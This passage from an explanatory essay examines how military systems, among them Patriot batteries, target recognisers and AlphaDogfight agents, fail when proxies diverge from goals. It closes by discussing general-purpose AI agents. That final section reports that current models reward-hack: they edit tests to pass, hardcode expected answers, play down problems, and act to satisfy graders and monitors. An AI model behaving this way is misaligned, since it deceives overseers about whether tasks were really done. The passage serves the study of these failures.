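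The crew mostly see the computers' conclusions, which MIT Technology Review described as icons on the control station's screen. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, describes two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After launch, the interceptor steers towards its target, which the newer type finds with its own radar.

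At every step, something the system can register takes the place of something the crew care about.

| Step | What the system registers | What that stands for | How the two can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Echoes that line up | One real object | Interference produces a track with nothing there |
| Classification | Speed, height and course | A kind of threat | A friendly aircraft flies a similar path |
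| Identification | A coded radio reply | Being on the same side | The transponder fails, or the codes don't match |
| Decision to fire | A button press, or no objection | Human judgement | The crew have a minute and trust the icon |
| Guidance | An echo near the expected place | The object on the original track | Something else is there |

If Hawley's account of the second shootdown is right, all of these substitutions failed in Iraq and Kuwait within eleven days in 2003.

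### A Tornado on its way home

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

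The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, appeared on their screen, heading straight at them. They had about one minute to decide. The system queried the track and received no reply. The track now met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

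Those criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the world's anti-radiation missiles fly at 700 to 3,500 kilometres an hour, while the type this enemy owns flies at 2,500 to 3,000. A rule that accepts the wider range would cover all of these missiles, but it would also accept a jet descending towards the battery at 800 kilometres an hour. The narrower rule would reject the jet, but it could miss a different type of missile that the enemy had recently bought.

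The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for returning to base, which planners had written without considering where the Patriot batteries were. Its path resembled a missile's only for a while. The board concluded that if the Patriot crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft changed course.

A correct IFF reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The board found that the Tornado's transponder had a fault its crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to query it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew reached their headquarters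 through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the sky.

According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), U.S. Central Command's own investigation attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British board agreed that a transponder reply would have prevented the shootdown, but it also listed the criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training as contributory factors. The British list is more useful to anyone building such a system, because transponders will sometimes fail and the criteria determined what happened when one did.

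### The F/A-18 and the missile that may not have existed

In response to the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby, which gave them time to check a target again before the launchers could fire. On 2 April, with this arrangement in place, Patriots shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two accounts of how it happened.

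*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) gives Central Command's account of the shootdown. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary did not explain how anyone could mistake a plane for a much faster missile.

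Hawley's account in *Patriot Wars* would explain why the interceptor went after an F/A-18. He wrote that there was no ballistic missile, only a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to come off standby fired. Its interceptor was a new type, the PAC-3, which destroys a target by colliding with it and switches on its own seeker during the approach. The seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

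Hawley's team had read documents from the official inquiries and interviewed people who knew the system, which makes his version hard to dismiss. But he published it almost 14 years after the event. Ten years before that, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), he had described the jet as misclassified as a ballistic missile, which is closer to the official account. Central Command attributed the failure to misclassification, whereas in Hawley's later version the system detected something that wasn't there, and the interceptor then guided itself accurately to the wrong object.

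His version also repeats the problem of the bridge order on a smaller scale. The tactical director meant to get ready, and a human gunner who heard the words might have asked whether they meant "shoot", but the launcher's only input was the position of a switch. In the official version, the second report was weaker confirmation than the operators thought, because two batteries that apply the same criteria to the same sky are likely to make the same mistake.

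In a third incident, between the two shootdowns, a pilot relied on a proxy. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes how a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 on 25 March. After receiving a warning that a radar had targeted the aircraft, the pilot attacked the battery. In that airspace, a radar lock normally indicated an enemy missile site.

### A rule built for a different sky

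The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley. In the late 1970s and early 1980s he had worked on studies of Patriot's design that suggested its automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, where situations are often ambiguous. An engineer at one of the main contractors once told him that they had adapted the mode's engagement logic from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space.

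At the altitudes where Safeguard would have been used in a nuclear war, almost anything on the right path would have been a warhead, and a mistaken shot would have done much less harm than a miss. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, returning bombers and stray signals, where the signs that worked well for Safeguard were much less reliable.

How well a sign works also depends on how often friends and enemies appear. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, counted nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights in the war. It estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations and the software mislabelled only one in a million, it would report two false missiles alongside nine real ones, so 18% of the apparent missiles would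 be friendly aircraft. American Patriot units did make eleven engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. The match is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, but the example shows that when real missiles are rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce a high proportion of false alarms. With 900 incoming missiles, the same two errors would be about 0.2% of the total.

The Defense Science Board concluded that the system's largely automatic operation and its crews' training to trust the software were suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war. For a trained agent, this would be called a distribution shift in frequencies. There were far more friendly aircraft per missile than the designers had planned for, although a Tornado looked the same to the radar as it always had.

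The crews were meant to catch such errors. Hawley's 2007 assessment, which a general requested after the war, explains why they didn't. Earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but operators' training never covered this. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles, the culture around it came to emphasise "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Crews trained by repeating drills until they could perform them well. The Army's inquiry called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

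An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened. Hawley thought that an automated system with a poorly trained crew was in practice fully automatic, and he doubted that even good training could make people reliable at catching a machine's rare errors. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence, and no Patriot fired again in that war. The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications.

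### A gun, a decoy and a battleship

Close-defence guns leave even less time to check a target. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, can track an incoming missile and shoot at it without a separate order. On 25 February 1991, the American frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles from the battleship USS Missouri, off Kuwait, with its Phalanx in automatic mode. The Missouri released chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material that can look like a ship on an enemy missile's radar. The Jarrett's gun fired a burst at the chaff. Nobody was hurt, but the Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds struck the battleship, one of which went through a bulkhead and a guest cabin.

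The Pentagon's account, GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, describes this as a malfunction during a real Iraqi missile attack. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it in a false alarm later that day, set off by smoke from a burning oil well, and says the gun locked on to chaff that had fallen between the two ships. If that is right, "malfunction" is misleading, because the gun detected, tracked and shot at a radar return without error, and the return gave no indication that a battleship lay behind the chaff. The Missouri's crew had released the chaff to exploit the proxy that Iraqi missiles used to identify ships, but the chaff also worked on an American gun.

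People do not always identify targets better than written criteria do. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. The crew had received repeated warnings of incoming cruise missiles and had about ten seconds to interpret what they saw. Iran's commander said an operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts infer that the system was probably in manual mode, because airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that the software's criteria would not have confused them. If they are right, a frightened crew assumed that anything on the screen that night was a missile and overrode a better rule.

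Telling friend from foe in a crowded sky remains hard, as two cases show. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified two American fighters returning from Yemen as cruise missiles and fired at both, destroying one, according to Task & Purpose's report on the Navy's investigation. On 1 March 2026, during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026). Without knowing what the software displayed, we can't tell how much it or the crews were to blame.

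### Rules that nobody wrote

The RAF board was able to determine that Patriot's criteria were too broad because people had written them down. A trained target recogniser has no written criteria, and it may have learned to sort its training photographs by something other than the target. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

Of 2,000 photographs used to train the bridge drone, half show an enemy truck. Because the photographers worked mostly in a desert, 950 of those trucks stand on dusty ground and 50 in front of green trees. Of the 1,000 pictures without an enemy truck, 100 show dust. Labeling pictures "truck" based only on whether they show dust would be correct for 950 of the pictures with an enemy truck and 900 of those without, or 92.5% overall.

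A real network will usually do better by combining signs. Suppose it gives 3 points for a truck-like shape and 2 for dusty ground, and labels an image "truck" at 4 points or more. A truck on dust scores 5 and an empty patch of dust scores 2, so the network classifies both correctly. A truck among trees scores only 3, so the network misses it. The rule makes 50 mistakes in 2,000 images, an accuracy of 97.5%. In a jungle, the drone would miss every truck, even though the network had learned much about what trucks look like.

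Once shape and dust together give the right answer on nearly every picture, too few errors remain to push the weight on shape much higher. Errors on the 50 trucks among trees still push it up somewhat, but the network may eliminate them by memorising a peculiar branch or shadow in each picture. Similarly, Brown and Young's maze agents learned less about a new feature when a familiar one already predicted the reward.

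Engineers normally test a recogniser on photographs they kept out of training. If those photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, they contain the same dust, and the recogniser will score about 97.5% on them too.

The shortcut can also be a feature of how the target appears in the training data. If every picture of a missile launcher was taken from the side by an aircraft, the network can rely on the outline of the launcher's side or the length of its shadow. If everyone in the training videos is walking, it can rely on their upright shape and the swing of their legs. All of these features do indicate the target in the training data.

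### Wrong, with 90% confidence

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an experiment described by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior U.S. Air Force intelligence officer. An experimental recogniser performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When it received data from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, by Simpson's estimate.

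The often-repeated figure of 90% was the program's confidence in its answers. If it was 90% confident in each of 100 answers, about 90 should have been correct, but only about 25 were, according to Simpson's figures. He blamed the people who had supplied the wrong training data.

High confidence in a wrong answer is less strange than it sounds. A typical network with two possible labels gives each a score and turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

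p(missile) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_missile − s_other))

A gap of 2.2 gives 90% confidence. The formula doesn't account for how closely the image resembles anything in training. If an overhead view of a fuel tank produces the patterns that went with missiles in training, the gap will be large and so will the confidence. As a safeguard, an engineer might program a drone to fire only when its confidence exceeds 80%, expecting it to hold fire in unfamiliar conditions, but a recogniser like Simpson's would often pass that check while being wrong.

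Simpson's account leaves the cause uncertain because the angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed together. The low score doesn't prove shortcut learning, since a missile seen from above may look too different from one seen from the side for anything learned about the first to help with the second. Telling these explanations apart would have required changing one factor at a time.

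Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, attributes brittleness to training data that comes too heavily from one vantage point. Companies that build driverless cars can film more pedestrians. Armed forces may have vast amounts of overhead video and almost nothing else, and they can't arrange to film Russian or Chinese missile launchers from other angles. They have increasingly relied on synthetic data, which is images that software generates from real ones. These images can supply missing angles and weather, but only those that the engineers think to include.

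### Eight Marines

The American military research agency DARPA ran a trial in Squad X, a programme developing sensors and autonomous systems to warn infantry of people approaching. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts the trial, drawing on Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the machine to provide training data. On the seventh, Phil Root of DARPA challenged them to touch the machine without being detected.

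Eight Marines tried to advance undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, and Root recalled that they giggled audibly the whole way. One stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he advanced.

The people in the six days of data were walking, so looking like a person walking was a reliable sign that a person was approaching. The Marines needed only one day to find ways to approach without showing that sign, though nobody had told them how the recogniser worked. A sentry who had never seen a box cross a field would still have gone to look at it, because the sentry knows that the job is to stop anyone from creeping up.

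This evidence is thin. It is one man's recollection of one day, the recogniser was trained on one squad, and there is no count of how often it detected people who walked normally. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't represent what AI could do by 2023. He expected adversaries to remain a problem, since people in a war will keep looking for whatever the machine has failed to learn. The dry summer in the bridge drone example was chance, but an enemy who knew about the drone would look for a ford.

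Drones are now disguised too. According to *Drones built to look like birds evaded detection* (Nieberg, 2026), birdlike drones built by the American company Ornadyne went undetected at an Air Force technology exercise. If defenders loosen their targeting criteria to catch such drones, they will presumably shoot at some real birds as well.

### Jungle, snow and missing figures

The best-known comparison across terrain comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage and which is now its main AI targeting system. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where the background was thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also performed poorly with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks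 that had lost their turrets.

This looks very much like the case of the truck among the trees, but people may also be harder to see in jungle. Human analysts' results on the same two sets of footage would help separate the two explanations. If the analysts dropped from 90% to 85%, most of the recogniser's decline would be due to the recogniser itself, whereas if they dropped to 50%, much of it would be due to the jungle. The turretless tanks are a clearer case, because a soldier who knows what a tank is can recognise one with its top blown off and see that it no longer needs attacking.

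Maven's managers knew about the problem early on. IBTimes UK reported that General Shanahan, who led the project in its first years, told reporters that a real location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals. He said the first five days of a deployment were therefore important for refining the algorithm. Analysts corrected its mistakes and engineers updated it. That can work well when a system only points things out to people, but a drone that fires by itself would shoot at the wrong things during those five days.

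It is hard to say how much recognisers have improved since then. The tests behind the 70% and 30% figures have no clear date, and there are no comparable public measurements from 2025 or 2026 of the same recogniser in familiar and unfamiliar terrain, weather or seasons. Jon Bateman, introducing an interview with Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, complained that the American government won't tell the public how its military AI works, or whether it works at all. Manson's reporting suggests that the old weakness persists. GZERO Media (2026) summarised it in May in the present tense, saying that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another.

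The supply of data has clearly grown. A single algorithm for Maven might have needed 10,000 accurately labelled images. Hale (2026) reported in June, in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'*, that the company Enabled Intelligence would use 500,000 hours of video from the war to train drones. This should help a great deal with mud, smoke and wrecked tanks, but the footage all comes from one war, and successive frames of the same field add little. As in CoinRun, the data can vary in many ways while the one feature that matters stays the same. According to Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, militaries are also considering updating drones' AI with new battlefield data during the fighting, which would shorten the time a recogniser is out of date.

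UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* reports that Ukrainian software detects Russian equipment in 2.2 seconds, but this figure doesn't measure accuracy in an unfamiliar place. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported in September that a Swedish drone had chosen and bombed a target itself, though it relied on a map that a person had drawn. One successful strike shows that such a weapon can work, but not how often it will.

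According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), a Russian drone chose its own target on 6 July and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Its recognition software may have mistaken a civilian vehicle or building for a military one, or it may have found what its makers had trained it to find. Calling the attack an error would require knowing what the makers meant the drone to attack.

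The Centre for the Governance of AI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* argues that drones cannot yet consistently carry out missions on complex battlefields without human control, but that general-purpose AI may change this. A large model has learned from far more varied data than a recogniser trained on 10,000 desert photographs, so it would probably identify a tank without its turret. But it is hard to fit such a model into a drone. The most capable models would probably have to run on computers elsewhere, connected by a radio link that an enemy can jam, and models small enough to run on board can do less.

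## Air-combat agents trained by trial and error

Some newer military systems learn how to act as well as what to recognise, much as the bridge drone did. Engineers train a policy by reward in a simulated aircraft, then install it in a real one. Alignment researchers also trained the CoinRun agent by reward, so these aircraft are the closest military match to the agents those researchers study. Outside the simulator, such an aircraft could suffer either a capability failure or goal misgeneralization.

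### Five rounds against Banger

In 2019 DARPA had eight teams build software to fly an F-16 in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. The contest, AlphaDogfight, took place entirely in simulation and ended in August 2020. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the organisers at Johns Hopkins University trained the best of the practice opponents. The agent learned by fighting earlier versions of itself, more often the stronger ones, and never from human flying. Once it won often enough, a copy joined the pool of opponents and training continued.

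The winning agent came from Heron Systems, a company in Maryland. It then fought a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, who flew in a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five rounds, and according to the Center for Public Integrity, Banger never fired a shot. The agent would turn straight at its opponent, fire as the two closed head-on and veer away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training, American pilots are normally not allowed to come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly. Keeping that distance prevents accidents, and it also makes sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the debris.

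Banger was arguably the one in unfamiliar conditions, because he had learned to fight under rules that forbid such passes, while the agent was fighting in the kind of simulation it had trained in. After four losses he said that "the standard things that we do as fighter pilots are not working", according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). He changed his tactics and survived longer in the fifth round.

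### What the reward paid for

The scoring explains the head-on passes. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe it in their account of Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone ahead of its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

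D = (3000 − d) / 2500

This gives 1 at 500 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. The simulator had no bullets or debris. A fight ended after 300 seconds, or earlier if an aircraft lost all its health from gun damage or by dropping below 1,000 feet. None of these rules penalized a near-collision.

Suppose two jets approach each other at 500 miles per hour each, and one keeps its gun on target as they close from 3,000 feet to 500, which takes 1.7 seconds. Damage builds up fastest at the end, so if the attacker breaks off at 1,000 feet, it does only 64% of the damage it would have done by continuing to 500. Continuing to 500 feet leaves about a third of a second to avoid a collision. The extra damage isn't worth that risk to a pilot, but the agent lost nothing by taking it.

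The final used the simulator and scoring that the teams had prepared for, and Heron's agent scored very well, so the passes were not goal misgeneralization. Nothing failed if the designers only wanted to see which agent could win the contest. But if they wanted tactics for real aircraft, this was a specification failure, because the rules left out debris and the risk of collision.

Lockheed's agent combined two policies trained to shoot and one trained to get behind the opponent, and another network chose among them ten times a second. It also beat the human pilot 5–0, but it lost the final to Heron by 16 kills to 4. It scored 7% more shots than Heron's agent, but from farther away. Inside 800 feet, it seemed to break off to get into a better position for the next pass, but in most rounds it didn't survive long enough to make one.

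Pope and colleagues suspect that their training caused this. To let the shooting policies practice more, they had given both aircraft ten times the normal health, so one exchange of fire rarely decided a fight. If they are right, the failure resembles goal misgeneralization, because the agent learned to seek a good position in long practice fights, where it was useful, and kept seeking one in short fights when it should have kept shooting.

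The formulas they published suggest a simpler cause. The contest's own score came too rarely to learn from, so the team trained the agent on additional rewards of their own design, a technique called reward shaping. Their reward for having the gun on target included a factor that shrinks at close range:

1 / (1 + e^(−(d − 1000)/50))

This factor is 0.98 at 1,200 feet but 0.02 at 800 feet, where the contest's damage rate was 0.88, close to its maximum. Inside 800 feet, the agent earned almost nothing in training for hitting its opponent but still lost points when the opponent hit it. Breaking off was a sensible response to that reward, which would make this a specification failure. Retraining the agent with normal health, and separately with a corrected reward, would show how much the health setting and the reward each contributed. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping often encourages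 unintended behaviour.

### Perfect knowledge of the enemy

The simulator also gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation. At 3,000 feet, the scoring cone extended about 50 feet to either side of the line of aim, so a modest error in locating the opponent would have made a shot miss. DeMay and colleagues list this perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the contest for DARPA, thought the winner might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" in the simulation.

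Pope and colleagues found that a network's outputs differed by about a millionth when they ran it with the same inputs on a different type of graphics chip. The agent acted 50 times a second, so these differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team suspected that the chips rounded numbers differently, and it trained the final agent on truncated numbers to keep its behaviour consistent. This kind of sensitivity can make an agent less competent, whatever its goal.

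### Into a real F-16

DARPA next moved agents of this kind into the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents had learned to dogfight through "billions" of simulations. The earlier simulated agents had not learned to follow training rules or avoid breaking the aircraft, as Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) notes, and the developers added such limits before the live flights.

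The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, when it first fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour, including in nose-to-nose passes. Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A and never had to take over. DARPA reported no violations of training rules, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. This fits the explanation that the contest's rules led to the 2020 passes, though it's unclear how much of the restraint the policies had learned and how much came from separate safeguards.

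After the first flights, DARPA (2023) acknowledged "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme's manager, said that gaps between simulation and reality remained after the dogfights, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Colonel James Valpiani, the head of the test pilot school, added that the agents had sometimes behaved in ways the testers didn't expect.

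Engineers revised the software overnight, and the crew could switch between versions of an agent in flight. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, puts the total at more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. This is a good way to find and fix problems, but the clean record spans many versions of the software. Even for a single version, 21 flights would be a short record, since an agent with a 13% chance of a violation on each flight would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 21 without one.

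Hefron said the purpose was to show that the Air Force could test such agents safely. The flights showed that, and also that skills learned largely in simulation can carry over to a real fighter. They give much less evidence about how an agent would cope with jamming, an unfamiliar aircraft or a second enemy. Finding out would take independent operational testing, and officials have kept even the results of the practice dogfights secret.

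### A clock that ran too long

A smaller project shows more clearly what can go wrong, because its researchers described their failures. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) built a drone with a 1.7-metre wingspan to intercept other drones. A neural network turned filtered data from a camera in the drone's nose directly into throttle and steering commands. They trained the network in simulation, rewarding it for closing on the target, keeping the target in view and reaching it quickly, and penalising it for violent manoeuvres or flying close to a stall.

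At first, the network also received the time since the engagement began. In the training schedule for the policy that eventually flew, the time limit for a chase rose from 20 seconds in the easiest stage to 45 in the hardest. In real flight, the network ran continuously while an operator switched its control of the drone on and off, so the elapsed time soon exceeded any value seen in training, and the drone behaved unpredictably. The researchers removed this input, which they thought was useless for making decisions.

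A network multiplies each input by a learned weight and adds up the results. With a hypothetical weight of 0.02 per second, time would contribute at most 0.9 during a 45-second chase but 12 after ten minutes, which could easily outweigh the inputs that describe the target. The agent's failure was one of capability, since the researchers describe erratic flying and no sign of a different goal. The agent in Monster Gridworld also ran for longer than it had in training, but it stayed skilful and kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Running past the training length can therefore cause either a capability failure or goal misgeneralization.

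Without the clock, the policy intercepted four of eight moving virtual targets, which software drew into the camera's view. It narrowly missed two and steered away from the other two, probably because the filter that tracked the target gave position estimates far outside the range seen in training.

The interceptor succeeded in three of six attempts against a real drone. In one of the failures, the detector had locked on to a bird or another aircraft, which the operators mistook for the target, and the interceptor chased it normally. This was a recognition error, although from the ground it would have looked very much like goal misgeneralization, because the interceptor was skilfully pursuing the wrong object. The policy received only an estimate of the object's position and motion, with nothing to identify it as a drone or a bird, so it could not have corrected the error whatever its goal.

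Some large differences between training and flight did little harm. After the flights, the researchers found a bug that had made turning about twice as hard in the training simulator as in reality. The policy had worked anyway, perhaps because training had varied the aircraft's properties by up to 30%.

Performance can also drop because a situation is harder, not just because it is unfamiliar. Training consisted mainly of chases from behind, and in simulation the policy's success rate fell from 83.3% in such chases to 47.2% when it approached at 45 degrees. A conventional method that simply steers towards the target fell to 29.2% at that angle even though it involved no training, so much of the policy's drop may reflect a harder task. But another conventional method did better than the policy at 45 degrees, so more practice from that angle might have helped.

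The policy also constantly swung the rudder back and forth, in simulation and in flight. The researchers considered whether this helped it to judge distance, find a lost target or slow down, and found evidence against each explanation. They never established what the movement was for, which is a reason not to infer an agent's goal too confidently from its behavior.

### One policy in five aircraft

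*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) provides a cleaner test of whether skill carries over. It simulates combat beyond visual range, where aircraft fight with long-range missiles. Every 0.4 seconds, a policy chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed, and decides whether to fire. A separate, conventional controller makes those changes by moving the throttle and control surfaces. It needs different settings for each type of aircraft because each type responds differently.

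Researchers trained a policy only on the F-16, then froze it and tested it in that aircraft and four others, with 960 fights per aircraft against a fixed opponent. They ran this test once with the correct controller settings for each aircraft and once with the F-16's settings throughout.

| Aircraft | Wins with its own settings | Wins with the F-16's settings |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.81% | 53.13% |
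| F-15 | 47.40% | 24.90% |
| F/A-18 | 22.00% | 1.88% |
| F-22 | 80.11% | 0.00% |
| F-4N | 32.47% | 26.04% |

Across the four unfamiliar aircraft, the policy's average win rate was 45.50% with the right controller settings and 13.21% without them. The policy was identical in both cases, so its goal cannot explain the difference. The drop was a capability failure in the controller, the software that carried out the policy's commands. In the F-22, the policy won either four fights in five or none, depending on the controller.

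The aircraft itself probably accounts for part of the low score in the F/A-18 even with the right settings, since a set of hand-written rules won only 11.41% of its fights in that aircraft, compared with 44.31% in the F-22. Sun and Tan also trained a policy on all five aircraft, which raised the average score across them from 46.96% to 55.29% with the right settings. With the F-16's settings, that policy still won only 0.34% of its fights in the F-22, so more varied training did not make up for a badly matched controller.

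These fights could not have revealed whether a policy had learned to attack the wrong aircraft, which is an important kind of wrong goal. Each fight had a single opponent, and when the policy decided to fire, the simulator chose the target and the missile.

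## Wrong goals in general-purpose AI agents

Each air-combat policy learned one job from one scoring rule. Developers train general-purpose AI agents on a wide range of tasks, from repairing software to answering medical questions, and score each kind differently. This variety should keep agents from learning narrow proxies, such as guarding the bridge or running to the right-hand wall, but doing whatever will score well is a proxy that fits nearly all of the tasks.

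### From text to tasks

Such an agent is built around a language model, a neural network that continues text. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, lists the stages of its training, in order, as pretraining, midtraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word from an enormous quantity of text. Midtraining continues this on a narrower selection, and in supervised fine-tuning the model imitates examples of good answers. By the time reinforcement learning begins and the model's work is scored, it can already hold a conversation and write a program. It has also learned a good deal about software tests, exam marking and how companies train language models.

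Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools. The model writes a command, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text that the model continues.

Suppose an agent is being trained to fix a program that sorts dates incorrectly. It makes eight attempts, and an automated grader runs a set of tests on each one, scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Two attempts pass, so the average score is 0.25. A simple version of a common training method subtracts this average from each score, which gives the two successes +0.75 and the six failures −0.25. The algorithm then makes everything the agent wrote in the successful attempts, including its reasoning, slightly more likely, and everything it wrote in the failed attempts slightly less likely.

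The developers want a program that sorts dates, but the score depends only on whether the tests pass. If the tests are good, an agent that aims to pass them will write the same fix as one that aims to sort dates. In the next task, the grader might check a proof or compare a summary with a list of facts. An agent that aims to score well has to work out what the new grader checks, but it can keep the same goal.

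Reward-seeking is behaviour aimed at whatever the agent expects to be scored well, rather than at the task the score was meant to measure. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for models that have some internal representation of a grader and act on it. By that standard, a boat-racing agent that circled for points and never finished the race was not a reward-seeker, because it had no concept of a grader, which a language model can have. A model may also try to satisfy a grader outside training, such as an evaluation or a monitor that watches it in use.

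### Scores that reward cheating

Graders are often flawed. An agent asked to repair code can sometimes pass the tests by editing them, and it then earns full marks without repairing the code. This is reward hacking, which *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes as scoring highly without solving the task in the intended way. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely write the expected answers straight into a program, train on test data, or play down problems. In the experiments of *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained on four games with built-in loopholes, such as a chance to tamper with the reward, often learned to exploit them without being told to.

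If an agent cheats because training rewarded cheating, that is a specification failure. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the training feedback was correct. Reward-seeking can develop in either case.

Suppose there are 1,000 training tasks, every grader is sound, and the agent can solve 60% of the tasks. It earns 600 points whether it aims to complete the tasks or to satisfy the graders, so the scores don't favor either goal. Now suppose 20 of the graders have a loophole. An agent that aims to satisfy the graders (a reward-seeker) passes all 20 of those tasks instead of 12 and earns 608 points, while one that aims to complete the tasks still earns 600. If the first run produced a reward-seeker, that would be goal misgeneralization, whereas in the second run flawed scoring gave the reward-seeker an advantage. Real training is more like the second run, since nobody has thousands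 of perfect graders, and it will often be impossible to say how much of an agent's reward-seeking came from the flaws.

Langosco and colleagues distinguished brittleness from goal misgeneralization by applying the original scoring to the agent's behavior in new conditions. This method helps less here, because a capable agent that seeks reward scores well wherever the original scoring applies.

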